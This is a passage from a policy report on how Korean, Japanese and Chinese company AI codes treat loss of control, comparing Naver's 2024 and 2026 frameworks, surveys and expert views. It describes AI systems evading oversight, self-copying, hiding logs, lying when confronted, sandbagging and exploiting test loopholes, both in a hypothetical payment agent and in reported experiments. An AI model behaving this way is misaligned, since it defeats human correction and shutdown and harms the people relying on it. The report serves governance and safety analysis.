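# Loss of control in Korean, Japanese and Chinese corporate AI codes

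## What loss of control means and how to look for it in a company document

Large technology companies in South Korea, Japan and China publish documents on how they intend to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). These range from one-page lists of values such as fairness and privacy to longer documents that include testing procedures and release rules. In this report, an "AI code" is any such public document. Many AI codes contain nothing about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. A few companies name the risk explicitly, and others address it only indirectly, with a phrase about human oversight.

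A claim that a company does not address loss of control therefore needs checking document by document, and the result depends on the definition. The risk appears almost everywhere if every mention of "human-centred AI" counts, but a search for only the exact words "loss of control" will miss companies that describe it in other terms.

### The definition

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition with the broadest backing. It says loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Over 100 experts contributed to the report. Korea, Japan and China all nominated advisers to it, and its industry reviewers included the Korean internet company Naver and LG AI Research.

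The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an announcement from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This includes cases where they could easily regain control later. This report's working definition is close to the panel's because companies that warn of AI escaping human control seldom say how hard it would be to regain it.

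Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. The system must have abilities that can undermine control, such as long-range planning, deception, evading monitoring or copying itself to other machines. It must have a propensity to use them that way. And people must have deployed it with access to important systems and permission to act in them. The propensity can arise without malice, because training can leave a model with a goal that differs from the one its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

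In February 2026 the same authors judged, based on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control in their severe sense. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that all three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Some experts call severe loss of control implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Because much of this evidence is recent, an omission in a company code from 2021 is easier to excuse than the same omission in one from late 2026.

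### Three risks that are easy to confuse with it

A hypothetical trading company in Seoul uses an AI agent, an AI system that acts with limited human direction, to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the office mailbox, use the accounting software and send payments.

A clerk tells the agent to pay three invoices from a supplier that does not exist, and keeps the money. This is misuse, because a person used the system for a harmful purpose and it followed his instructions.

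On another day the agent reads 1,500,000 won as 15,000,000 and overpays. The accountant notices, switches the agent off and gets the money back. This is an ordinary malfunction, which Bengio and colleagues cover in a separate section. Their real cases include legal briefs citing precedents that do not exist, and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Agents make such failures riskier because an error can do harm before anyone has looked at it.

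Now suppose the agent has to ask a manager before each payment, and it asks 200 times a day. By the second month the manager can still reject payments but approves everything unread, including a payment the company has already made. This is over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

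In the last version, the company has told the agent to keep overdue invoices at zero. The accountant notices odd payments and withdraws the agent's permission to pay. But the agent has already found an administrator's password in the mailbox and used it to open a second account. Payments continue, and entries disappear from the log. When the IT staff shut the agent down, a copy is still running on a rented server. This is loss of control by the definition used here, because people have noticed the problem and tried to stop it, and the usual means have failed. It would probably fall short of the severe version, because the company can still call its bank to freeze the account.

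The boundary of loss of control is not always clear. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Over-reliance on AI across a whole society could also weaken human control, even if no system resisted it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind, which is the only kind this report counts.

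A document can cover the three neighbouring risks thoroughly and still omit loss of control, so the distinctions matter in practice. A notice from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), may contain an example. It reports that the head of Korea's AI Safety Institute announced a Korean edition of the international report, with 26 domestic cases fitted to its structure. The topics KDI mentions are technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and hallucination (a model's invention of facts). Loss of control is not among them, though KDI gives examples and not the full list. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a heading for loss-of-control risk assessment, apart from the one for system evaluations.

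### What each kind of document can bind a company to do

Ethics principles are short statements of value, such as "we put people first" or "our AI is fair". Staff can cite them when they object to a project, and critics can quote them back at the company. Outsiders cannot enforce them, and the wording is usually too general for anyone to prove a breach.

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories. A company that includes loss of control in its taxonomy has at least admitted that the risk exists. Its reviewers may then have to consider the risk when they assess a product, but the taxonomy alone doesn't require anyone to test for it.

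Safety frameworks go further, because in them a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a limit, often a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds the specified safeguard or stops. According to a table by Bengio and colleagues, Naver's framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse, and rules out deploying any system that Naver rates as high-risk.

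This is the closest a company comes to writing a rule for itself, but the company can also rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the framework of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that. The commitments can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies, found some so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the median.

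In a joint pledge, several companies sign one text, as seventeen Chinese companies did in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. If a company breaks its promise, the other signatories and any government that hosted the signing can point this out, but they cannot fine the company. Because the text has to suit every signatory, its language tends to be general.

Of the documents compared, only laws bind a company without its agreement, and only within their scope. Korea's AI Basic Act sets duties for AI in critical sectors, among other things. California's SB 53 requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, so a document that began as voluntary now has legal consequences. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how such new laws will affect practice.

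Official guidance describes what a government expects of companies, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, is one example. Guidance can still matter when it supports a law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

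The Frontier AI Safety Commitments matter more here than the other joint pledges because they have signatories from both Korea and China and call for a safety framework from each signatory. The British and Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises.

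The first five commitments deal with risk. Signatories assess a model's risks across its life, including before release. They set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. They describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and the steps they will follow if a model reaches one. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds. They also promise to keep improving these practices. Under the sixth commitment, they assign people and resources to the work. The last two concern openness. Signatories publish how they carry out the commitments, apart from details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and they explain what part outsiders play, if any. Each company was to publish its framework by the next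 summit, in France in February 2025.

The commitments never mention loss of control. The signatories promise to manage "severe risks", and each company decides which risks those are. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gives one example of what a framework might examine, "the risk of misuse of technology by bad actors". In the same release, Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI research in China, read the commitments differently and called for thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control". Both readings fit the text, so a signatory could write a framework entirely about misuse without breaking its promises.

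A second loophole is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. A company whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has nothing to report.

Sixteen organisations initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu. On 7 February 2025 MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported four more signatories: the US companies Nvidia and Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated the same day. The 20 signatories include two Korean companies, three Chinese companies and no Japanese ones. LG, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are not on the list. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,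 only twelve of the 20 had published a framework for severe risks by December 2025.

### A four-level scale for reading the documents

The scale below is this reference's own; no regulator or institute uses it. The clauses are invented.

| Level | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the risk | "Our AI treats every customer fairly and protects personal data." |
| 1 | Only general words on human oversight or controllability | "People oversee our AI, and we keep it controllable at all times." |
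| 2 | Loss of control, named | "Highly autonomous AI may come to act outside human control." |
| 3 | Loss of control, named with a test, a threshold or a required action | "To prevent loss of control, we test whether a new model will disable its own monitoring. If it does, we do not release it." |

A sentence about AI that resists shutdown or copies itself without permission counts as level 2, even if the company doesn't use the English phrase "loss of control" or a literal translation of it. A promise that staff can always switch a system off counts as level 1 unless the company connects it with a system that might evade the switch, because factory machines also have off switches for ordinary faults. Warnings to users about trusting AI too much do not reach level 2 either. "Controllability" (可控) needs particular care in Chinese texts, where it can also refer to secure supply or to control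 of content.

The scale measures only what a company has written about loss of control. The Seoul commitments include thresholds and a promise to stop, but they are at level 0 because they don't mention loss of control or even human oversight. A company at level 0 may run good tests that it never publishes, and a company at level 3 may have run none.

### Content tests and behaviour tests

Level 3 covers very different kinds of testing. A content test checks what a model says in reply to a prompt. The tester asks for instructions for making a weapon, or tries to get the model to break its safety rules, and then reviews the answer. Many safety benchmarks work this way, and they suit misuse well because the answer itself is often harmful.

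In a behaviour test, the tester gives a model tools, a task and a simulated workplace, then examines the record of its actions. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled the simulated oversight and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

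In a content test, testers would ask the office agent, "What would you do if the accountant told you to stop?" Almost any current model will answer that it would stop. In the behaviour test, they leave an administrator's password in a mock mailbox, withdraw the agent's payment permission halfway through the job and check whether the payments stop. Only the behaviour test directly addresses loss of control, so if a company's document lists only content tests for this risk, those tests are unlikely to detect it.

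Behaviour tests also have a serious flaw, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can act differently. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A failed behaviour test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

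## Three views of why the risk is missing and whether it matters

When a company's AI code doesn't mention loss of control, the omission can seem dangerous, because a company is unlikely to test for a risk it has not named. It can also seem sensible if the company mainly runs services whose users face more immediate harms. A third view is that the risk may not be missing, because the code covers it under another name or because handling it is the government's job.

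The three views are reconstructed from public comments and from research, company and government documents, because few people hold any of them as a position on company codes. Most of the executives, officials and scientists below were responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called on 12 September 2026 for frontier developers to slow down. Their comments show how seriously they take loss of control and who they think should manage it. The speakers are mostly Korean and Chinese. Japan's position is drawn mainly from its company codes and official guidance.

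### A dangerous gap

The case begins with ordinary risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During identification, staff look for risks, describe them and commonly enter them in a register. They then estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable and work to reduce it. If loss of control never enters the register, nobody sets a limit for it, so no test result can exceed one. A developer whose register for the office agent lists only fraud and payment errors has no reason to run a behaviour test on the agent.

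Records of past incidents are a poor substitute for listing loss of control as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention, and that past incidents cannot reveal failures that have not yet happened. A company that builds its list of risks from user complaints would have the same trouble identifying a rare but severe failure.

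Kim Myung-joo, who heads Korea's AI Safety Institute, argues much of this case. In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *AI Safety Institute Head Kim Myung-joo: "AI Risks Are Only Beginning"*, he said Korea must prepare for harm that AI does while working on its own, as well as for misuse. An agent can have wider permissions than its user expects and carry on without checking, and the victim may be someone who has never used AI. He considers content tests inadequate for agents and calls for testing their behaviour in a virtual environment. He also wants people to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a second AI to monitor the agent at work.

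Most of his examples are malfunctions by the definition used here, because the user could still switch the agent off. He also did not criticise company codes for leaving out loss of control. But a code that covers only harmful answers gives the company no reason to run the tests he wants.

Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University in Seoul, thinks testing a model by itself is not enough. At a government committee's seminar on 1 October 2026, Choi described an in-house experiment in which a model became much better at cybersecurity tasks once the researchers combined it with an agent (Kim Dong-won 2026, *No Slowing Down on AI*). Choi called for tests of the whole system and for ways to block harmful actions and trace accidents. Choi also considers existing Korean categories, which single out sensitive uses and large amounts of training compute, inadequate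 for frontier risks (Seo 2026, *Vice-Chair Ha Jung-woo: Safe Frontier AI Capability Is a Necessity*).

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and his co-authors wrote in a recent paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But a warning in a research paper does not commit DeepSeek to any test or limit.

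The Korean reporter An (2026) comes closest to criticizing the codes themselves. The column *AI's Makers Warn of Danger* argues that separate company standards have limited effect, and calls for a shared Korean code of conduct with concrete rules for how AI behaves. It cites a Microsoft draft that would bar AI systems from resisting correction or shutdown.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a company does not test for a risk because it does not name it. Ziosi and colleagues also describe open-ended methods, in which staff ask "what if" questions about a system, which can reveal a risk that appears on no list. A long list can also mislead, because readers may assume it is complete. An omission is a good reason to ask a company what it tests, but it does not prove that the company tests nothing. Suspicion is stronger when a company has named the risk and then dropped it, because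 unfamiliarity cannot explain the change. Naver's 2024 framework named loss of control, whereas the risk list in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is based on misuse.

### Sound priorities

Safety staff have limited time. A company that mainly runs search, shopping or messaging can already see harms to its users, such as scams, wrong advice or leaked data. If its chatbot has modest abilities and no tools, testing whether it would copy itself to another server takes time away from those problems and will probably find nothing.

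Naver's explanation comes from its AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, who said the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people, as Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*. Ziosi and colleagues lend this some support, finding that many frontier developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how companies deploy it and what it can access.

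Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, makes the argument about capability. At Huawei's conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, reporters asked him about American calls to slow AI development. Reuters summed up his answer in the headline *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). ITHome's *Huawei's Eric Xu Responds to US Calls to Slow AI Development* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on the exchange as Huawei published it. Xu said that American developers have more computing power, so perhaps only they know how complex their models are. He said Chinese developers need to speed up until they can feel the risks themselves, and may then come to share the Americans' concern. He also called for a balance between development and risk management.

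Xu has a commercial interest in faster development, since Huawei makes AI chips and is trying to produce more of them, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Huawei: China Not Advanced Enough to Meet US-Style Frontier Risks*. The bigger difficulty is that a developer would need some way to recognise, before an accident, that it had reached the dangerous level. A behaviour test for loss of control is an obvious candidate.

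Another argument concerns competition. In *AI Slowdown Debate Complicates Korea's Strategy* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, and an unnamed professor both worry about "kicking away the ladder", meaning that safety standards designed for the leaders could stop other companies from catching up. This is a reasonable objection to expensive evaluations, but a weaker one to naming the risk, which costs a small company almost nothing. Kim Dong-hwan wants standards that vary with the size of the company and the risk of the model, but someone still has to assess a model's risk before the standards can vary with it.

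The same divide had appeared in November 2025 over the draft decree for Korea's AI Basic Act. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while people in industry said it would hinder competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

Kim Sung-hoon, the head of the Korean AI developer Upstage, went further at the October seminar. He said that if Korea stops along with everyone else, it will be left crawling on the floor. He wants Korea to reach self-improving AI, and in Seo's account he would consider safeguards and pacing only after that. Kim Dong-won's report differs slightly, quoting him as wanting to get there "safely but very fast". The order matters because Amodei fears that safety research and control will fall behind when AI begins to improve itself, so safeguards added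 afterwards may come too late.

Two other Korean speakers want fast development with more checking. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the government committee's security panel, said verification, incident reporting and the ability to recover should improve faster than the risks grow. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at KAIST, expects companies to continue their internal research regardless of any agreement, so he wants products checked before public release and inspected regularly, as buildings and factories are.

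The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes the most detailed case for judging systems by their performance. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, written before the AI Basic Act took effect, ITIF objects to using training compute to decide which systems need extra safety measures (the draft threshold was 10^26 operations). Researchers at Stanford found compute a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers can change a model greatly through fine-tuning, which takes little extra compute, and faster chips and better algorithms make any threshold out of date. ITIF wants Korea's AI Safety Institute to test systems after release in high-impact fields, record their failures and publish the findings. It expects the Act's long risk reports to become a box-ticking exercise.

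A company could accept ITIF's whole argument and still name loss of control as a risk, because ITIF's objections are to the compute threshold and the paperwork. ITIF's remedy, tests that begin after release, also cannot catch an accident during a pre-release evaluation, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

Supporters of this view can also point to OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2, which now looks premature. In 2019 the company delayed the model's full release for fear of misuse, and critics later called this an overreaction, as Kim Dong-won recalls in the article on Korea's strategy. Amodei, who worked on GPT-2, has said the delay was a trial run for releasing more powerful systems responsibly. That is a reasonable defense of the delay, but it leaves open when a company with weaker models should start taking precautions.

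### Other names, or the state's job

Searching Korean or Chinese documents for "loss of control" may miss passages that address the risk in other words. Thorbecke reports an argument by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. Qian's point concerns research, but the same could be true of safety documents. In Korea, for example, the AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI to put human oversight in place, according to ITIF. A company that complies will have people supervising its system even if its ethics principles don't mention losing control of it.

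The other half of this view is that the risk is the government's responsibility. A government can compel every developer and is responsible for national security, so one more sentence in a voluntary code may add little. Chinese officials do treat the risk as their responsibility. According to Thorbecke, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which China released in September 2026, describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control. Xi Jinping has also said that AI must stay under human control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay the same month on six main risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime. In Korea, the authorities are updating their security guidance as companies deploy agents that need little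 supervision, according to *South Korea updates AI safeguards as Microsoft sets shutdown rules* (Wang, 2026).

These warnings are evidence against a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom. But they do not explain why a particular company left the risk out of its code. Linking the two is an inference, so this is the most speculative of the three views.

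Treating human oversight as a synonym for loss of control is also a problem, because an oversight clause usually assumes that the system will obey the person who steps in. Such a clause therefore reaches only level 1 on the four-level scale.

Leaving the risk to the state works only if the state can examine the models. Kim Myung-joo said in the November interview that companies do not let his institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, and that the institute has no power to approve or stop a release. Korean companies could therefore be leaving the risk to a government that needs their permission to test for it. The government's national ethics principles, finalised in August 2026, are voluntary guidance on values such as privacy, fairness and safety, and An finds them too general.

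### What 96 Korean experts said

A survey from the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a Korean state-funded body, gives a more systematic picture of expert opinion. *Comparing Korean and Overseas Experts' Views of AGI Safety and Governance Practices* (Jeong, 2024), published on 31 December 2024, reports the answers of 96 Korean experts. The survey concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The analysis is Jeong's and not ETRI's official position.

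Loss of control was the experts' most common reason for considering AGI a risk (20.7%), followed by disinformation and the manipulation of opinion (13.5%) and dual use, meaning harmful uses of technology that also has legitimate ones (11.7%). Each expert could give up to three reasons, so these percentages appear to be shares of all answers, not of experts. They are consistent with a total of 266 answers, 55 of them for loss of control. If that total is right, about 57% of the experts chose loss of control.

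The same experts were not especially alarmed about AGI as a whole. Only 10 of the 96 picked it as the greatest threat to human survival, while 49 picked climate change and 26 picked nuclear war. About 48% thought AGI's potential benefits outweighed its risks, and 28% thought the opposite.

Jeong also asked how strongly the experts agreed with 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements and the overseas figures come from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, which the researchers took to include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The table shows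 average agreement with seven of the statements.

| What AGI developers should do | Korean experts | Overseas experts |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.64 | 1.90 |
| Publish their views on AGI risk | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| Stop development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| Commission outside audits of powerful models before release | 0.91 | 1.80 |
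| Have a significant share of staff work on safety rather than capability | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| Increase the compute and data for their largest models only gradually | -0.17 | 1.16 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | -0.69 | 0.64 |

The Korean experts supported risk assessment almost as strongly as the overseas group. The big differences were over outside audits, staffing and anything that would slow development. This fits Kim Dong-hwan and Kim Sung-hoon's worries about competition, since a company allowed to grow only gradually will find it hard to catch up.

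The statement that matters most for company codes is that developers should publish their views on AGI's risks and benefits and on how much risk they would accept during development. Korean experts agreed with it slightly more than the overseas group did, so their reluctance to slow down isn't evidence that they approve of companies staying silent about these risks.

Opinion also varied within each group. Koreans who develop AI averaged 0.83 across the statements, while those who study law and institutions averaged 1.23. Among overseas respondents, AGI lab staff were the most supportive, averaging 1.54.

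The comparison has serious limits. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that this probably favoured experts they already knew. The Korean sample included AI developers more generally, so some of the difference may come from profession rather than nationality. Jeong's results appeared more than a year and a half after the overseas survey. Translation may also have affected the answers, since the statement on evaluating "dangerous capabilities" became one about a model's potential for harm. Jeong's slides contain two different Korean averages for the monitoring of released systems, 1.47 and 1.63. The question about reasons for AGI risk was only in the Korean survey, so the 20.7% has no overseas counterpart. All of these answers predate the agent incidents of 2026.

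Newer surveys leave most of this open, and none of the figures below measures expert concern about loss of control. *Technological Cooperation among Korea, China and Japan* (EA-RTM, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 69 senior experts in Korea, 140 in China and 31 in Japan by a joint project of the three countries' engineering academies, but it is about sustainability and about robots and other physical AI. Ipsos (2026) measured the public mood and found that 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea were excited about AI. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports that 80% of 1,028 students surveyed at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 expected AI to do more good than harm.

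A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests one source of the disagreement. The experts fell into two groups: one saw AI as a controllable tool, the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who see AI as a tool would naturally write a code about its users.

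### The four disputed questions

The three views part on four questions.

1. What do the texts say? If clauses on oversight and controllability turn out to cover systems that resist correction, much of the silence disappears. If they only require a person to approve a hiring decision, the risk really is missing.

2. Are the systems capable enough? Xu's argument could hold for one company and fail for another in the same country. Thorbecke cites the US company Frontier Security, which found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. A company that only adds a small chatbot to its shopping site is in a different position.

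3. Do written promises alter conduct? Those who see a dangerous gap assume that naming a risk leads to testing for it. If ITIF is right that safety paperwork becomes box-ticking, a company that names loss of control may be no safer than one that doesn't, and the omission costs little.

4. Does the gap hinder cooperation? Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally called SAFA, to set common standards for testing frontier AI and responding to accidents, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI Safety Becomes an Exclusive League*. It could start work by early 2027. A company with no stated position on loss of control would have little to contribute to such talks, or to the direct exchanges between Chinese and American companies that Thorbecke recommends. Kim Dong-hwan would rather set the standards through the UN and the OECD. Kim Myung-joo thinks Korea's place in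 international talks depends on having frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it, in which case better wording in company codes would not be enough.

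## What Korean companies' codes say

Naver, LG AI Research, Samsung Electronics, KT and Kakao all publish documents on AI safety, but of the latest ones, only LG's lists loss of control as a risk. Naver named it in 2024 but left it out of the 2026 revision. Kakao has a line about AI systems that operate abnormally, while Samsung and KT write almost entirely about harmful, biased or unreliable output. Yet LG did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the summit pledges that Naver and Samsung both signed.

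### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver runs a large Korean search portal and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. It published its first AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit. The framework divides public fears about AI into "loss of control" and "misuse" and sets out a separate procedure for each.

Naver's framework defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that Naver's press release put in its opening lines. The Seoul trading company's runaway office agent would fall far short of that definition, so Naver could have followed its framework fully without testing for a failure like that.

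The Korean version is more guarded than the English. In English, Naver describes a concern that AI "could spiral out of human control" and says it takes the risk seriously. In Korean, Naver writes that the risk does not grow steadily as performance improves, but that "there is a view" that it could arise if systems become advanced enough. It then presents its reviews as a response to society's concern. The English could therefore suggest that Naver shares the concern, which the Korean attributes to others.

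Naver's tool for this risk, the AI Risk Assessment Scale, mainly sets when AI systems should be reviewed. It divides them into hyperscale AI, frontier AI (the most capable systems that exist or soon will) and future AI. Naver planned to review frontier systems every three months, and sooner if a system's abilities had grown sixfold. It suggested training compute as a rough measure of ability, so a model trained with six times the compute of its predecessor would be due for an extra review at once. Naver put off setting a schedule for future AI until people know what such systems can do.

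A model's review cycle depends on whether it is labelled hyperscale or frontier. In the web version of the framework, Naver (2024) gives the cycle for hyperscale AI as "non-existent", and no figure separates the two labels. The sixfold trigger also has the weakness that ITIF sees in any compute threshold. The gain in Choi Dae-seon's experiment would not have set it off, because that gain came from combining a model with an agent.

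A bigger omission is that Naver promised to watch for "signs of alarm" but didn't describe any for the reviewers to look for. The evaluation work it did describe tested only the content of models' answers. Naver had built Korean datasets on social bias and sensitive topics, and in April 2024 it helped run a public challenge in which participants tried to make language models give harmful answers in seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks.

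Naver also didn't explain what it would do if a review for loss of control found a problem. The framework's firmest rule, against deploying high-risk systems, applies only to misuse, although the table by Bengio and colleagues lists it beside both misuse and loss of control. In the misuse procedure, Naver considers whether a system has a general purpose or a special one, such as developing biochemical substances, and how much it needs safeguards. It releases and then monitors general-purpose systems with little need for safeguards, and holds back those with a greater need until the safeguards work. It releases special-purpose systems only to authorised users, and does not deploy them at all if they also have a high need for safeguards.

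### What version 2.0 changed

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The framework calls its predecessor a "Beta" and reclassifies "the misuse risks defined in" the Beta as risks that may arise within AI services. It has no similar statement about loss of control, and that phrase does not appear anywhere in the English text.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
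| Starting point | Loss of control and misuse | The earlier misuse risks |
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly by capability and purpose | AI services, including how they combine models |
| When | Every three months or after a sixfold rise, for loss of control | Before and after launch, depending on the service's impact |
| Strictest measure | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then continued evaluation |
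| AI agents | No mention | A general passage near the end |
| Working-level body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board of directors | Board of directors |

The new taxonomy has nine categories, each pairing one of three groups that Naver wants to protect with one of three values. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. One category, for instance, is harm to users' economic value. Naver names the categories without giving examples and treats them as a starting point for reviewing each service.

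The grid sorts harm by who suffers it, not by what caused it. If Naver's AI Shopping Agent kept placing orders after a customer had withdrawn its permission, the loss would belong in the cell for users' economic value, and Naver explicitly includes harm "caused by the AI service itself". The grid therefore covers the consequences of losing control, but nothing in it prompts a reviewer to check whether the agent stops when told to. A reviewer could fill in the same cell after considering only fraudulent sellers.

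Naver then applies its strictest treatment to services that are in sensitive fields, as defined by the AI Basic Act, and could have a high impact on people. These get an impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards. The matrix has no "do not deploy" box. Naver still decides after each safety evaluation whether a service meets its standards, so a bad result could presumably stop a launch, but the company no longer states as a rule that it would.

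Naver's evaluation covers whether a service "operates as intended" and "whether it produces harmful or inaccurate outputs". The first criterion could include a test of behaviour, since an agent that ignores a withdrawn permission is not operating as intended, but Naver gives no further detail. The second is a test of content.

Naver discusses agents on the last page of text. It notes that its services increasingly "reason and act within the scope delegated by users", and it promises to examine "risks that need to be newly defined". Naver describes only agents that stay within that scope, although an agent that exceeds it is an obvious candidate for such a risk.

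Naver says it revised the framework because it is putting AI into more of its services, those services now combine several models, and the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. These reasons explain why Naver added services to the framework, but not why it removed loss of control. The use of several models could even be a reason to keep it, because Naver warns that combining models may create new risks. Naver also writes that AI safety is moving "beyond theoretical discussion" towards real problems. A reader could take this as a comment on loss of control, but Naver does not make the connection.

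*If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver is building on its own services instead of competing with global technology companies over general-purpose language models. This strategy fits a framework about services, but Naver has not given it as a reason for dropping the loss-of-control risk.

### Whether the old reviews continue

Naver does not say in version 2.0 whether the three-month cycle and the sixfold trigger still apply. Its website still carries the 2024 framework, but someone has edited the file since, because it lists as its manager the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up only in March 2026. The edit may have changed little more than the front page, since a later passage still assigns working-level discussions to the old Future AI Center. The edit is therefore not evidence that anyone still carries out the reviews.

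In September 2026 Naver released an *AI Safety Progress Report* on how it applies version 2.0. Jeong Seung-won (2026), reporting on the release in *Naver Unveils AI Safety Management System 'ASF 2.0'*, writes that the framework covers the performance and risk level of AI models as well as the protection of users and services. If that is accurate, version 2.0 may still include some review of the models themselves.

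Edaily's *Naver to Manage AI Safety by Service* (2026) mentions 110 risks and 10,000 checks, and explains that the same model can pose different risks in search, shopping or weather services. This list is much more detailed than the framework's nine cells, so Naver's internal checks could cover an agent that evades control, even though the framework omits loss of control.

If Naver had kept to its timetable for even one frontier model, it would have completed eight reviews by the time version 2.0 appeared. A published summary of any of them would show what the company considered a warning sign.

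### LG's 226 risks

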